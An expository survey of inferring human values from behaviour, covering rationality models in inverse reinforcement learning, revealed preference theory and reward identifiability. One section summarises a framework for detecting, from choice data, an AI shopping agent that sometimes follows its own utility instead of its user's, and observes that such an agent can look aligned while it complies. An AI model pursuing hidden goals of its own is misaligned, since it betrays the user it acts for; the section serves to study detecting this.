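# Inferring human values from behaviour when the model of rationality may be wrong

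## Choices, preferences and models of rationality

Preference inference is the attempt to learn what someone values by observing what they do. Economists use it to estimate what consumers want, and AI researchers use it to give machines goals that are hard to write down by hand. Either way the observer needs a record of behaviour and also a *rationality model*, an assumption about how a person's preferences produce their behaviour. (Papers also call it a behavioural model, a human model or a planner.)

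The assumed model of rationality matters because one action can have several explanations. Suppose a person who says they want to diet eats cake every evening. They may value the cake more than the diet. They may value the diet more but lack the self-control to keep to it. Or they may underestimate the calories in a slice so badly that they think they are still dieting. All three explanations predict that the person will eat cake tomorrow evening, but they call for different help. A friend who believed the first would leave the person alone, while one who believed the second might offer to keep the cake at their own house.

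Watching a person eat on more evenings would not settle whether they are having lapses of self-control. City St George's' *Much of what we know about self control may be wrong* (2019) reports an argument by the researchers Scopelliti, Vosgerau and Huh that a lapse depends on the person's own long-term goals and on whether they expect to regret what they eat. Neither can be observed from the eating itself. The AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans give an example that doesn't involve temptation, in which someone takes a drug well known to be ineffective. The person might wrongly believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each possibility leads to a different conclusion about their preferences.

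### Preferences, utility and choice functions

A preference is a particular person's ranking of one option, X, above another, Y. If they can compare every pair of options and never rank options in a circle, an observer can usually summarise their preferences with a *utility function*, which gives X a higher number than Y exactly when the person prefers X to Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) separates two kinds of utility. Ordinal utility records only the order, so the numbers 3, 2, 1 serve as well as 100, 2, 1. Cardinal utility also records the size of the gaps, which researchers usually measure with lotteries. If someone is indifferent between B for certain and a fair coin toss between A and C, B lies halfway between A and C on their scale.

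A *menu* is the set of options available in one choice, and a *choice function* gives the option or options that a person chooses from each menu. The simplest way to link preferences to choices is to assume that people choose the best option on the menu. If someone picks X when Y is available, an observer can then infer that X is at least as good as Y for them, provided that their choices are consistent across menus.

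This rule already assumes a model of rationality. Each evening the cake eater can choose cake or no cake, and they choose cake, so according to the rule they prefer cake. The model leaves out weak self-control and mistaken beliefs, even though no evidence has ruled them out. How much this omission matters depends on the choice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a choice between two sweets may express a preference fairly directly, whereas a choice of degree course depends on what the student believes the course will lead to.

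### Decisions that unfold over time

Diets, careers and car journeys involve many linked choices, and the standard model of such problems is the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states (for a dieter, their weight, their hunger and what is in the fridge) and a set of actions (eat the cake, skip it). A transition function gives the probability of each next state after an action. A discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay.

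A *reward function* R gives a number to each state, action or transition, and represents what the person values. A *policy* gives their action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The value of an action combines the immediate reward with everything that can follow:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ R(s, a, s′) + γ · (the highest Q(s′, a′) over actions a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and the formula assumes that the person acts as well as possible from then on. Suppose eating cake gives a reward of 5 tonight and a loss of 8 one step later, and skipping it gives 0. With γ = 0.9, the value of eating is 5 − 7.2 = −2.2, so the best action is to skip. With γ = 0.5, it is 5 − 4 = 1, so the best action is to eat. The reward function is the same in both cases, so an observer who wants to infer the rewards from the person's eating must also assume something about discounting.

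### Inverse reinforcement learning and its three standard models

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from a policy, or from samples of it, whereas reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward function. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the rationality model as a function f that turns any reward function into a policy. IRL inverts f by searching for a reward function R such that f(R) = π, where π is the observed policy. Usually several reward functions fit, even when f is correct. A Bayesian version starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function and updates it according to how likely that candidate makes the observed actions.

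Economists have worked on nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that they have arrived at similar mathematics despite their separate origins. Most IRL work uses one of three choices of f.

**Optimality.** The person only ever takes actions with the highest value:

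π(a | s) > 0 only if Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, b) for every available action b

This is the strictest of the models. A single slip by the person is enough to rule out the reward function they really have.

**Boltzmann rationality.** Better actions are exponentially more likely, but any action can happen:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), with the sum over all available actions b

The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows without limit their choices approach optimality.

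**Maximum causal entropy.** The person maximises reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable:

expected value of Σ γᵗ [ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ)) ]

H is the entropy of the person's action probabilities in a state, and α sets its weight. The entropy is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this entropy bonus lets an algorithm treat poor actions as random mistakes, so that every set of demonstrations is possible under the model. They also explain that the entropy is "causal" because it counts only the randomness in the person's actions, given what the person knows when acting. Ordinary entropy over whole histories would also count the randomness of the world, and maximising it would model people as preferring risky outcomes.

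In a one-off choice, the second and third models give the same probabilities, with β equal to 1/α. Their predictions can differ when one choice leads to another. Suppose a person chooses between a street with two cafés and a street with one, where every café is worth 1, there is no discounting, and α and β are both 1. A Boltzmann-rational person values the streets equally and takes each half the time. In the maximum-entropy model, the later choice between two cafés adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the value of the two-café street, so the person takes it two-thirds of the time. An observer who sees someone take that street two-thirds of the time will conclude that the cafés are all equally good if they use maximum causal entropy, but that the cafés on that street are better by about 0.69 if they use the Boltzmann model.

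Boltzmann models usually treat the randomness in people's choices as error, but it can also stand for reasons the observer cannot see. Rawat and Rust show that economists get the same probabilities as the maximum-entropy model by assuming that each person always picks the best option, but that part of the reward is hidden from the observer. For example, the person may have a headache, or a friend may work at one of the cafés. If these hidden parts follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, choices look random to the observer in exactly the way the formula describes. So a model can fit the data perfectly and still not show whether an unusual choice was a mistake or had a good reason behind it.

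### One set of choices, several values

Suppose someone chooses between A and B many times and picks A 73% of the time. Nothing follows from the choice, so Q is just the value of each option. Dividing one Boltzmann probability by the other and taking the logarithm gives:

log( P(A) / P(B) ) = β · ( Q(A) − Q(B) )

The left side is log(0.73 / 0.27), which is about 1. If β = 1, then A is worth 1 more than B. If β = 0.1, A is worth 10 more, because a person that careless would need a much larger difference in value to pick A so often. Under the optimality model, A and B must be worth the same, since anyone who valued A even slightly more would pick it every time. The inferred difference between A and B is therefore 0, 1 or 10 from the same data, depending on the model.

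Choice data do not separate the scale of a person's rewards from the amount of noise in their choices. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) follows the usual practice of fixing the noise parameter at 1 and measuring rewards in the resulting units. This seems harmless for one person whose β never changes, because multiplying every value by ten leaves every ranking the same. It can cause errors when β varies, with a lower β meaning noisier choices. Suppose a person picks A over B 73% of the time in the morning, when β = 1, and C over D 73% of the time late at night, when they are tired and β = 0.1. The gap in value between C and D is then ten times the gap between A and B, but a model with a single β will estimate the two gaps as equal.

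Other models can change which option a person is inferred to prefer. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2018) considers a dieter choosing between a donut and a kale smoothie. A fast, impulsive system values the donut at 1 and the kale at 0, while a slower, deliberate system values the donut at −1 and the kale at 1. The deliberate system makes the choice, but overriding the impulse reduces the payoff by ψ. Kale is therefore worth 1 − ψ and the donut −1, so the dieter takes the donut whenever ψ is greater than 2. An observer who assumes optimality will then infer a preference for donuts. On Peysakhovich's model, the same dieter prefers kale by 2 points but finds the impulse too hard to override. This conclusion depends on Peysakhovich's explicit assumption that the deliberate system's goals are the person's true ones.

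*Misspecification* is a mismatch between the model and the process that produced the behaviour. Skalse and Abate think that no realistic model of human behaviour will entirely avoid it, except perhaps in narrow domains. In a plain-language summary, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), they add that the three standard models essentially assume that people are noisily optimal, and that human data differ observably from data generated on that assumption. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the everyday example of a viewer who tries many genres of film before discovering that they like thrillers most. A model that assumes the viewer already knows their taste will treat the early experiments as preferences.

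### Imitating people and learning what they want

How much a wrong model matters depends on what the observer wants the reward function for. One use of IRL is imitation, as when a robot learns to drive by watching skilled drivers. Skalse and Abate point out that for this purpose the inferred reward need not match the driver's real intentions, as long as it helps the robot copy the driving. Gleave and Toyer give a mathematical reason. Suppose the driver's reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from the kerb, with unknown weights. A robot whose expected total for each feature matches the driver's will earn the same expected reward as the driver whatever the true weights are, even if it has inferred them wrongly.

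The other use is to find out what the person wants, usually to do something for them that they have not done themselves. Here a wrong reward does direct harm. An assistant that imitates the cake eater only has to predict that they will eat cake, but one that is meant to help must decide whether to order more cake or suggest keeping none in the house, and the competing explanations lead to opposite choices. Peysakhovich shows that applying standard IRL to people with two conflicting systems can result in recommending interventions that leave them worse off by their own goals.

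Accurate prediction is a poor safeguard against inferring the wrong values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that models the person as enjoying boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) mentions a more realistic case, the daily smoker who wishes to quit. A system could easily predict that this person will smoke and still get their values wrong.

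Economic policy raises the same problem. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated the preferences of Danish car buyers and then simulated a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol. The simulation predicted more revenue, less carbon dioxide and greater welfare for most citizens. If Denmark made the change, it could measure the revenue and emissions, but the gain in welfare would be much harder to check, because it depends on whether the inferred preferences are correct, and therefore on the rationality model used to infer them.

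Can an observer with the wrong model of rationality still infer people's values from their behaviour? If the answer depends on how the model is wrong, which errors are tolerable, and what evidence other than behaviour could correct the rest?

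## The case that consistent choice reveals preference

Revealed-preference theory, the most optimistic answer, holds that an observer can infer a person's preferences without knowing how the person makes decisions. If the person's choices are consistent in the way the theory requires, the observer can find a utility function that those choices maximise and use it as a record of the person's preferences. The observer can check for this consistency, so data could refute the assumption that people choose the best option.

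### Demand theory without utility

The economist Paul Samuelson started revealed preference theory in 1938. Economists already explained demand with ordinal utility, but many thought nobody could measure it. According to Beck (2024) in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Samuelson wanted to eliminate "the last vestiges of utility analysis" and derive the same predictions from observable choices alone.

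Samuelson's replacement was the *weak axiom of revealed preference*: someone who chooses x when y is available never chooses y over x when x is available. This sounds too thin to predict anything, but it does. Suppose a shopper buys basket x at prices p. The price of tea then rises, the shopper receives just enough extra money to afford x at the new prices p′, and they spend it all on a different basket y. They chose y while x was affordable, so the weak axiom implies that y was too expensive back when they chose x. Writing p·x for the cost of basket x at prices p:

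p′·y = p′·x and p·y > p·x, so (p′ − p)·(y − x) < 0

Only the price of tea has changed, so y must contain less tea than x. Utility theory makes the same prediction, but we can derive it here without referring to utility.

The weak axiom compares only two options at a time. Someone who picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each from a menu of two, never breaks it, yet no utility function can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed the *strong axiom*, which forbids such cycles of any length. According to Beck, this yielded the one implication of utility theory that Samuelson had been unable to derive, a symmetry between goods. If the shopper's income is adjusted as above, a small rise in the price of tea changes coffee purchases by as much as an equal rise in the price of coffee changes tea purchases. Utility theory and the revealed preference theory now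 had the same implications for demand. Economists therefore had a way to derive utility functions from choices, although Samuelson had set out to get rid of utility.

### Afriat's theorem

Houthakker's result concerns a complete demand function, which gives a shopper's purchases at every possible price. Real records contain a finite number of purchases, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how economists can use such records.

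A bundle of goods x is *revealed preferred* to a bundle y if the shopper bought x when y would have cost no more, or if a chain of such purchases links x to y. The *generalized axiom* requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, the shopper never buys y when x would have cost less. Unlike the strong axiom, it allows a shopper who likes tea and coffee equally to buy one today and the other tomorrow when both cost the same.

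Afriat's theorem states that a finite set of purchases satisfies the generalized axiom exactly when there is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function that every purchase maximises within its budget. (Concave means, roughly, that further units add no more utility than earlier ones did.)

A shopper who makes the following two choices fails the test. When the first good costs 1 and the second costs 2, they buy two units of the first and four of the second, written (2, 4), for 10. They could have bought (4, 2) for 8 and spent the remaining 2 on more of either good. When the prices are swapped, they buy (4, 2) for 10, although (2, 4) would have cost 8. Each bundle is revealed preferred to the other. Indifference can't explain the switch, because the rejected bundle was cheaper both times.

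Afriat's method shows the same failure in numbers. It looks for a utility level u for each purchase and a positive weight λ, which stands for the value of a little extra money at that point. For every pair of purchases i and j, the numbers must satisfy:

uᵢ − uⱼ ≤ λⱼ × (cost of bundle i at prices j − cost of bundle j at prices j)

For this shopper the conditions are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when the weights are positive.

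Now suppose the shopper had bought (4, 3) at the first prices and (3, 4) at the second. Each bundle costs 10 at the prices where the shopper buys it and 11 at the other prices, so the choices do not conflict. The conditions become u₂ − u₁ ≤ λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ λ₂. Setting both utility levels to 0 and both weights to 1 satisfies them. Afriat's construction then gives any bundle (a, b) a utility equal to the smaller of a + 2b − 10 and 2a + b − 10, and each purchase maximises this function within its budget.

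Other numbers also fit the shopper's choices. With the weights still at 1, an economist could set u₂ to 1 and leave u₁ at 0, or set u₁ to 1 and leave u₂ at 0. The original utility function, with both at 0, ranks the two bundles equally, the second ranks (3, 4) higher, and the third ranks (4, 3) higher. So a perfectly consistent record can leave open which of two bundles the shopper prefers, although further purchases may narrow the possibilities.

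Cozic (2025), in *The roles and import of revealed preference theory*, describes two achievements of theorems like this one. They characterise a model of choice by stating which patterns of behaviour fit it, and they identify its components by stating how far behaviour determines them. Economists who have fitted a utility function to choices from some menus can use it to predict choices from menus they have not observed. They also need to assume very little about what people care about. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, notes that people who consistently seek pain and suffering could satisfy the axioms of ordinal utility as easily as people who pursue their own interests.

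### Three claims beyond the theorem

Afriat's theorem gives the conditions under which economists can describe purchases as maximising some utility function. People who speak of "revealed preference" often slip from this into one of three further claims.

- **Definition:** a preference is nothing more than a pattern of choice.
- **Evidence:** a person's choices are evidence of their preferences. On a stronger version, they are the only evidence economists should use.
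- **Welfare:** satisfying the preferences that people's choices reveal makes them better off.

The theorem does not establish what preferences are, whether choices are evidence of the chooser's own preferences, or whether those choices are good for the chooser. Its proof holds whether preferences are mental states that cause purchases or just convenient summaries of purchases. An assistant who buys groceries to suit an employer's tastes may satisfy the generalized axiom perfectly, but the fitted utility function will describe what the employer likes. To infer the assistant's own preferences, an observer has to know whom the assistant is shopping for. A daily smoker who wishes to quit can buy cigarettes with complete consistency at every price. The fitted function will rank cigarettes highly, but nothing in the proof connects that function with the smoker's health or happiness.

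Failing the test proves less than it seems to, as well. The inconsistent shopper above buys four units of whichever good is dearer. Perhaps they take a high price as a sign of quality. In that case they may have a perfectly stable preference for quality, and the apparent inconsistency comes from what they believe about prices. (Amartya Sen's counterexamples, in which people have good reasons to choose differently from different menus, also separate consistency from rationality.)

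### Are preferences just patterns of choice?

Most of the recent philosophical argument concerns the definition of preference as choice. *Revealed-Preference Theory* (Hausman 2011) quotes the economists Gul and Pesendorfer as saying that in the standard approach the terms "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous. This definition is attractive because if preferring cake just is choosing it, preference and choice can't differ, and a wrong model of rationality can't lead us to infer the wrong preference.

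The main objection is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Hausman borrows an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala in which Vincent and Tony both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed. They make the same choice despite having different preferences.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts the point about beliefs but denies that it refutes the theory. Thoma argues that it shows only that economists need a limited amount of psychology to describe the options. They should describe Tony as choosing from a menu without Pizza Vesuvio, because that is the menu he thought he had. Once they describe the options correctly, a preference can still be a pattern of actual or hypothetical choices. In Beck's account of the proposal, a description must fit the person's beliefs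 and include any perceived feature whose presence or absence would change their choice.

Beck's reply depends on that last requirement. If a feature changes someone's choice, the straightforward explanation is that they care about it. An economist who follows Thoma's rule therefore has to find out what motivates the person before deciding what the options are, and the behavioural definition was supposed to make that information unnecessary. The two sides would then be looking for the same facts under different names. In the case of the shopper who trusts high prices, an economist can remove the inconsistency by redescribing the goods as "dear tea" and "cheap tea", but the purchase record alone gives no reason to choose that description over the original one.

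Thoma also argues against the rival view that preferences are mental states. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma opposes the consensus that decision theory gives a tidied-up version of everyday psychological explanation. Everyday desires are coarse, such as liking coffee more than tea. But someone with that desire might drink tea before an important meeting to calm their nerves. A consistent ranking then has to cover options such as "coffee on a day without a meeting" and "tea on a day with one", and people rarely form attitudes that detailed before choosing. Thoma concludes that the preferences in economic models cannot be ordinary mental states. Beck answers that a preference could be the whole mechanism that produces the choice, including parts that are inactive on days without a meeting and parts the person is unaware of. This is a *functionalist* view,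 which defines a mental state by its causes and effects.

Clarke (2020), in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, examines this alternative using a model in which Eve has utility 100 for hearing an Aerosmith song and 80 for a Beyoncé song, and expects the top card of a deck to be a diamond with probability 25%. A gamble that plays Beyoncé on a diamond and Aerosmith otherwise has an expected utility of 95, and the reverse gamble has 85. The model therefore predicts what Eve would pick from any menu of these gambles and the two songs. If economists ultimately want to know only whether these predictions are true, they need not care whether anything in Eve's head corresponds to the 100, the 80 or the 25%.

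According to Clarke, functionalists face a dilemma. If they count anything with the right causes and effects as a psychological variable, their claims about Eve's mind amount to claims about what Eve would choose. If they are stricter, they commit themselves to risky claims about how the brain works and how easily people's dispositions change. Clarke also separates the definition from the stronger claim about evidence, since psychological findings could help test the mapping even if the mapping contains no psychology.

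Beck thinks that attributing a functionalist preference does add information beyond a summary of choices. Suppose an economist observes the coffee drinker only on days without meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits those choices perfectly but misdescribes the mechanism, which would produce tea before a meeting. This argument works against anyone who equates preferences with the choices a person has actually made. It is weaker against Clarke and Thoma, who can include the choices a person *would* make. Hausman objects that a hypothetical choice is a prediction about a choice, not a choice itself. To make the prediction, the economist must credit the person with a disposition to choose coffee if they believed it was on offer, and Hausman counts such a disposition as a mental preference.

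Another objection is that preferences can't explain choices if they are just choices. "She ordered the falafel because she preferred it" would then seem to mean only that she ordered it because she ordered it. Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that the objection relies on the wrong theory of explanation. On a unificationist theory, scientists explain an event by showing that it fits a pattern shared by many others, so a preference can explain one choice by connecting it to the person's other choices.

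Beck mostly attacks a different defence, which says that one choice can cause another. Suppose someone picks coffee over tea, and also picks a coin toss for coffee over a coin toss for tea. If the preference for coffee is just the first choice, then changing only that choice should change the second choice too. But if a friend bumps their hand so that they pick up the tea, whatever produced their liking for coffee is still there, and they will still take the coin toss for coffee. This seems right to me about causes, but it leaves Vredenburgh's unificationist answer largely intact.

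The behavioural definition of preference is defensible only if it includes beliefs and hypothetical choices, and an observer can then no longer use it to avoid psychology. Accepting the definition also would not help the cake eater's friend, who could say with certainty that the cake eater "prefers" cake but would still have to work out whether to bring some.

### Hausman's alternative

Hausman thinks that economists already use a different concept, even if some of them describe it otherwise. In their models a preference is a *total subjective comparative evaluation*. It is comparative because it ranks alternatives, and subjective because it ranks them as the person understands them. It is total because it includes everything that affects the person's choice, from moral commitments to whims, except their beliefs and constraints.

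Hausman argues that economic models need preferences over things nobody gets to choose. A voter chooses how to vote but has preferences about who wins. A player in a game has preferences over outcomes that depend on the other player's move. A voter's past votes between candidates P and Q help predict a vote between R and S only insofar as they are evidence of which policies and personalities the voter likes.

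This account rejects the definition but allows choices to count as evidence of preference, provided the observer also knows something about the chooser's beliefs. It also undercuts the welfare claim, because satisfying a real preference need not benefit the person who has it. In Hausman's example, Abigail wants the Republicans to regain the Senate but is rightly convinced that this won't affect her interests, or even that a Democratic Senate would be better for her.

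Hausman's concept does not solve the cake problem, however. If a preference includes everything that influences a choice except beliefs and constraints, then it includes cravings, and the person with weak self-control prefers the cake when they eat it. Hausman accepts that the standard model is uninformative when the question is how desire, intention and self-control interact. An observer could therefore infer a person's total evaluation correctly and still not know which part of it the person would endorse.

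### How good is choice as evidence, and as a target?

The modest claim that choices are evidence of preferences is well supported. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared how well AI agents predicted a person's later choices when given either that person's earlier choices or their written description of their preferences. Agents given the earlier choices did better on average, and about as well as a standard economic model of attitudes to risk. As few as two observed choices could be enough to match the written descriptions.

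That result is striking for anyone who would rather ask people what they want. But the experiment scored the agents on whether they matched further choices, so an agent that had learned someone's regular mistakes would also score well.

The stronger version, that economists should use only choices as evidence, looks wrong. Beck describes two neighbours who both refuse to contribute to a Christmas fair. One hates Christmas fairs, while the other would like the fair to happen but expects nobody else to pay, and regrets that it won't happen. The regret is evidence that this neighbour would contribute if others did, and an observer who ignores it can't find this out until the others pay. Beck accepts the tools that Samuelson, Houthakker and Afriat developed, as long as economists supplement them with other kinds of evidence.

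The welfare claim has the least support. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) considers revealed preferences as a possible target for AI systems, and lists as advantages that the data are accessible and that welfare economists have studied the approach thoroughly. But it finds no clear reason to give these preferences authority over what an AI should do, and suggests that satisfying them may be only a very weak proxy for something like happiness or autonomy. Behavioural welfare economists have tried to strengthen the connection between choice and welfare by deciding which choices should count.

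### Applying revealed preference to AI agents

Hausman concedes that the behavioural definition has one advantage, in that it applies to things without human minds, such as committees and robots. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, applies it to AI agents that choose on someone's behalf, for example when shopping, and asks whether an analyst can tell from the choices if the agent is following that person's preferences or its own.

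The framework assumes that the person has a utility function u, that the AI has its own utility function v, and that each on its own would follow the *Luce rule*, choosing every option with probability proportional to its utility. (This is the Boltzmann model in another notation, with u equal to exp(βQ).) The AI follows the person's rule with probability α and its own the rest of the time:

P(AI picks x from menu S) = α · u(x)/Σu(y) + (1 − α) · v(x)/Σv(y), with the sums over all options y in S

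Suleymanov calls α the AI's *compliance* and the similarity of u and v its *alignment*. The distinction matters because a badly misaligned AI behaves just like an aligned one as long as it always complies, but not once its compliance drops.

What gives the AI away is a particular kind of inconsistency. Under the Luce rule, the odds between x and y are the same whatever else is on the menu. A mixture of two different Luce rules breaks this property. Suleymanov works through an example with these probabilities:

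| | x from {x, y, z} | y from {x, y, z} | z from {x, y, z} | x from {x, y} | y from {x, y} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| AI agent | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 7/15 | 8/15 |

On the larger menu the AI looks indifferent, but removing z changes its odds between x and y from 1:1 to 7:8. Suleymanov measures this change by cross-multiplying the AI's probabilities on the two menus, which gives 1/3 × 8/15 − 1/3 × 7/15 = 1/45. A similar calculation that pairs the AI's probabilities with the person's gives 2/45. Dividing the first result by the second gives α = 1/2, so the AI complies half the time. Subtracting the person's share from the AI's choices then leaves the AI's own utilities, which are in the ratio 1:2:3 for x, y and z, the reverse of the person's 3:2:1.

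An analyst who observes the choices of both the person and the AI can recover both utility functions, unless the two choose identically, in which case full compliance and full alignment look the same. Suleymanov shows that when the analyst sees only the AI's choices, and there are at least four options, both utility functions are still recoverable except in coincidental cases. The analyst can then learn how far apart the two sets of preferences are but not whose is whose, because an AI that follows the person three-quarters of the time produces the same data as one that follows them a quarter of the time with the two utility functions swapped.

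All of this assumes that the person's choices follow the Luce rule. Suleymanov points out that the assumption does little harm in a laboratory, where researchers can generate the person's choices artificially or check real choices against the rule. Outside the laboratory there is no such check. If a dieter follows one Luce rule on three-quarters of occasions and a more impulsive one on the rest, an AI that copies the dieter perfectly will make choices with exactly the form that the framework attributes to a misaligned agent. An analyst who trusts the model will conclude that the AI has goals of its own, even though the conflict is entirely the dieter's.

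## What inverse reinforcement learning recovers when its rationality model is right

Inverse reinforcement learning extends revealed preference from single choices to sequences of choices. A shopper who buys one basket when they could have afforded another reveals a preference between the baskets, and someone who picks one action over another in a Markov decision process likewise reveals a preference between two futures. The observer has to infer the reward at each step from these preferences, and can only partly determine it even with unlimited data and exactly the right rationality model.

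### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

In a known environment, the conditions for optimal behaviour are linear inequalities in the rewards, much like Afriat's inequalities for purchases, so a computer can search for rewards that satisfy them. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) discusses how giving every state the same reward always satisfies them, because every action is then optimal. Afriat's theorem excludes constant utility by requiring utility to increase with the quantity of each good, but IRL has no such requirement.

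Allowing for noise in the person's choices doesn't remove the problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use the maximum causal entropy model and let rewards depend on the state and the action. They take any policy that gives every action some probability, and any number v(s) for each state. They then prove that exactly one reward function produces that policy and makes v(s) the value of being in each state:

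R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · (expected value of v(s′))

The observer can measure the first term, but v can be chosen freely. A problem with three states and two actions has six rewards to find. The observer learns only three independent numbers from behaviour, because the two action probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves three numbers undetermined, one per state, however long the observer watches the person.

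This makes IRL weaker than Afriat's test, which an inconsistent shopper can fail. Unless the observer restricts the rewards, the maximum-entropy model can fit any policy of this kind in a single environment. The simplest fit sets every v(s) to 0 and α to 1, so that the reward for an action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. Rawat and Rust warn that this reward reproduces any behaviour perfectly but generally isn't the true one. It would imply that someone who drives to work nine days in ten does so only because driving is immediately rewarding, with no thought for the future. Cao and colleagues think that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly assume such short-sightedness.

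### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described the main source of this freedom in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, with Φ = 0 for any state where the process ends. Then change the rewards as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential shaping*. To see why it leaves behaviour alone, add up the changes along a path that starts in s₀ and passes through s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each step as usual:

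[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁), the second subtracts it, and later terms cancel the same way. After T steps, only −Φ(s₀) and γᵀΦ(s_T) remain, and the second goes to zero as T grows when γ is below 1. The total for every path from s₀ therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), and the differences between paths do not change.

For example, suppose someone at home can go straight to a café, where their outing ends, or exercise at the gym first and then go to the café. Let γ = 0.9, and let the potentials of the three states be 1 for home, −10 for the gym and 0 for the café.

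| Step | Original reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to café | 5 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 4 |
| Home to gym | 3 | 0.9 × (−10) − 1 = −10 | −7 |
| Gym to café | 5 | 0.9 × 0 + 10 = 10 | 15 |

Before shaping, the direct route is worth 5 and the gym route is worth 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5. After shaping, the direct route is worth 4 and the gym route is worth −7 + 0.9 × 15 = 6.5. Both values fall by 1, so the gym route is still ahead by 2.5. In either case, an optimal person goes to the gym, and a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 goes about 92% of the time.

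The two reward functions seem to describe different people, though. The first person likes the gym, while the second dreads it and puts up with it because the café is so good afterwards. The functions also rank the starting points differently. Under the first, starting at home is better (7.5) than starting at the gym with the exercise already done (5), but under the second, starting at the gym is much better (15 against 6.5). The person never chooses where to start, so their behaviour doesn't show which ranking is right.

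Ng and colleagues proved that shaping preserves the best policies and that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change is guaranteed to preserve them without further assumptions about the environment. The guarantee depends on the discount factor. If γ falls to 0.5, the person with the original rewards still goes to the gym (5.5 against 5), but the person with the shaped rewards goes straight to the café (4 against 0.5).

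### Redistributing reward over next states

Another kind of freedom appears when an action can have several outcomes. Suppose someone takes a bus that is on time half the time, and that arriving on time is worth 4 to them and arriving late is worth −2. The bus is then worth 1 on average. It would also be worth 1 to someone who values both outcomes at 1, or to someone who values being on time at −10 and being late at 12. All three will make the same decisions about the bus.

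*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines *S′-redistribution* as any change to the rewards that keeps the expected reward of every action in every state the same. Such a change can set the rewards for impossible transitions to any value.

Redistribution is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. If a new timetable makes the bus punctual nine days in ten, the ride becomes worth 3.4 to the first person, still 1 to the second, and −7.8 to the third, who may start walking. Skalse and colleagues prove that this effect is unbounded. Wherever the transition probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one, one can pick any value for the action in the new environment and find a reward function that produces it while fitting the old behaviour perfectly. To make the bus worth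 100 under the new timetable, an observer can assign 124.75 to being on time and −122.75 to being late, which still averages 1 under the old timetable.

Assuming that rewards depend only on the state and the action rules out redistributing reward among outcomes. But it also assumes that the person doesn't care which outcome they get, apart from its effect on later rewards. Even then, the reward function isn't fully determined, because Cao and colleagues make the same restriction and still have one free number per state. Rawat and Rust point out that the remaining reward functions can predict different behaviour once the transition probabilities change.

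Researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot with an imitation method whose learned reward also encoded facts about the training environment. When they disabled two of its legs, the robot failed completely. Another method, adversarial IRL, fits a reward and a shaping term separately. Using only the reward part, the robot learned to crawl. That method's theoretical guarantee requires each action to have only one possible outcome and rewards to depend only on the state, so it would not cover the bus passenger.

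### What optimal and noisy behaviour leave open

Skalse and colleagues determine exactly which reward functions an observer can tell apart under each standard model. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, the reward functions that fit their behaviour are exactly those that differ from the true one by potential shaping and redistribution. The same is true under the maximum causal entropy model.

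Optimal behaviour narrows down the possible rewards much less. An observer can assign any value to each state and still find rewards under which the best actions achieve those values exactly and all other actions fall short by any amount. In the gym example, if the café is worth 5 by either route, any gym reward above 0.5 makes going to the gym the best choice. Someone who always goes could value it at 0.6 or at 600. If the person is instead Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and goes 92% of the time, the reward must be about 3.

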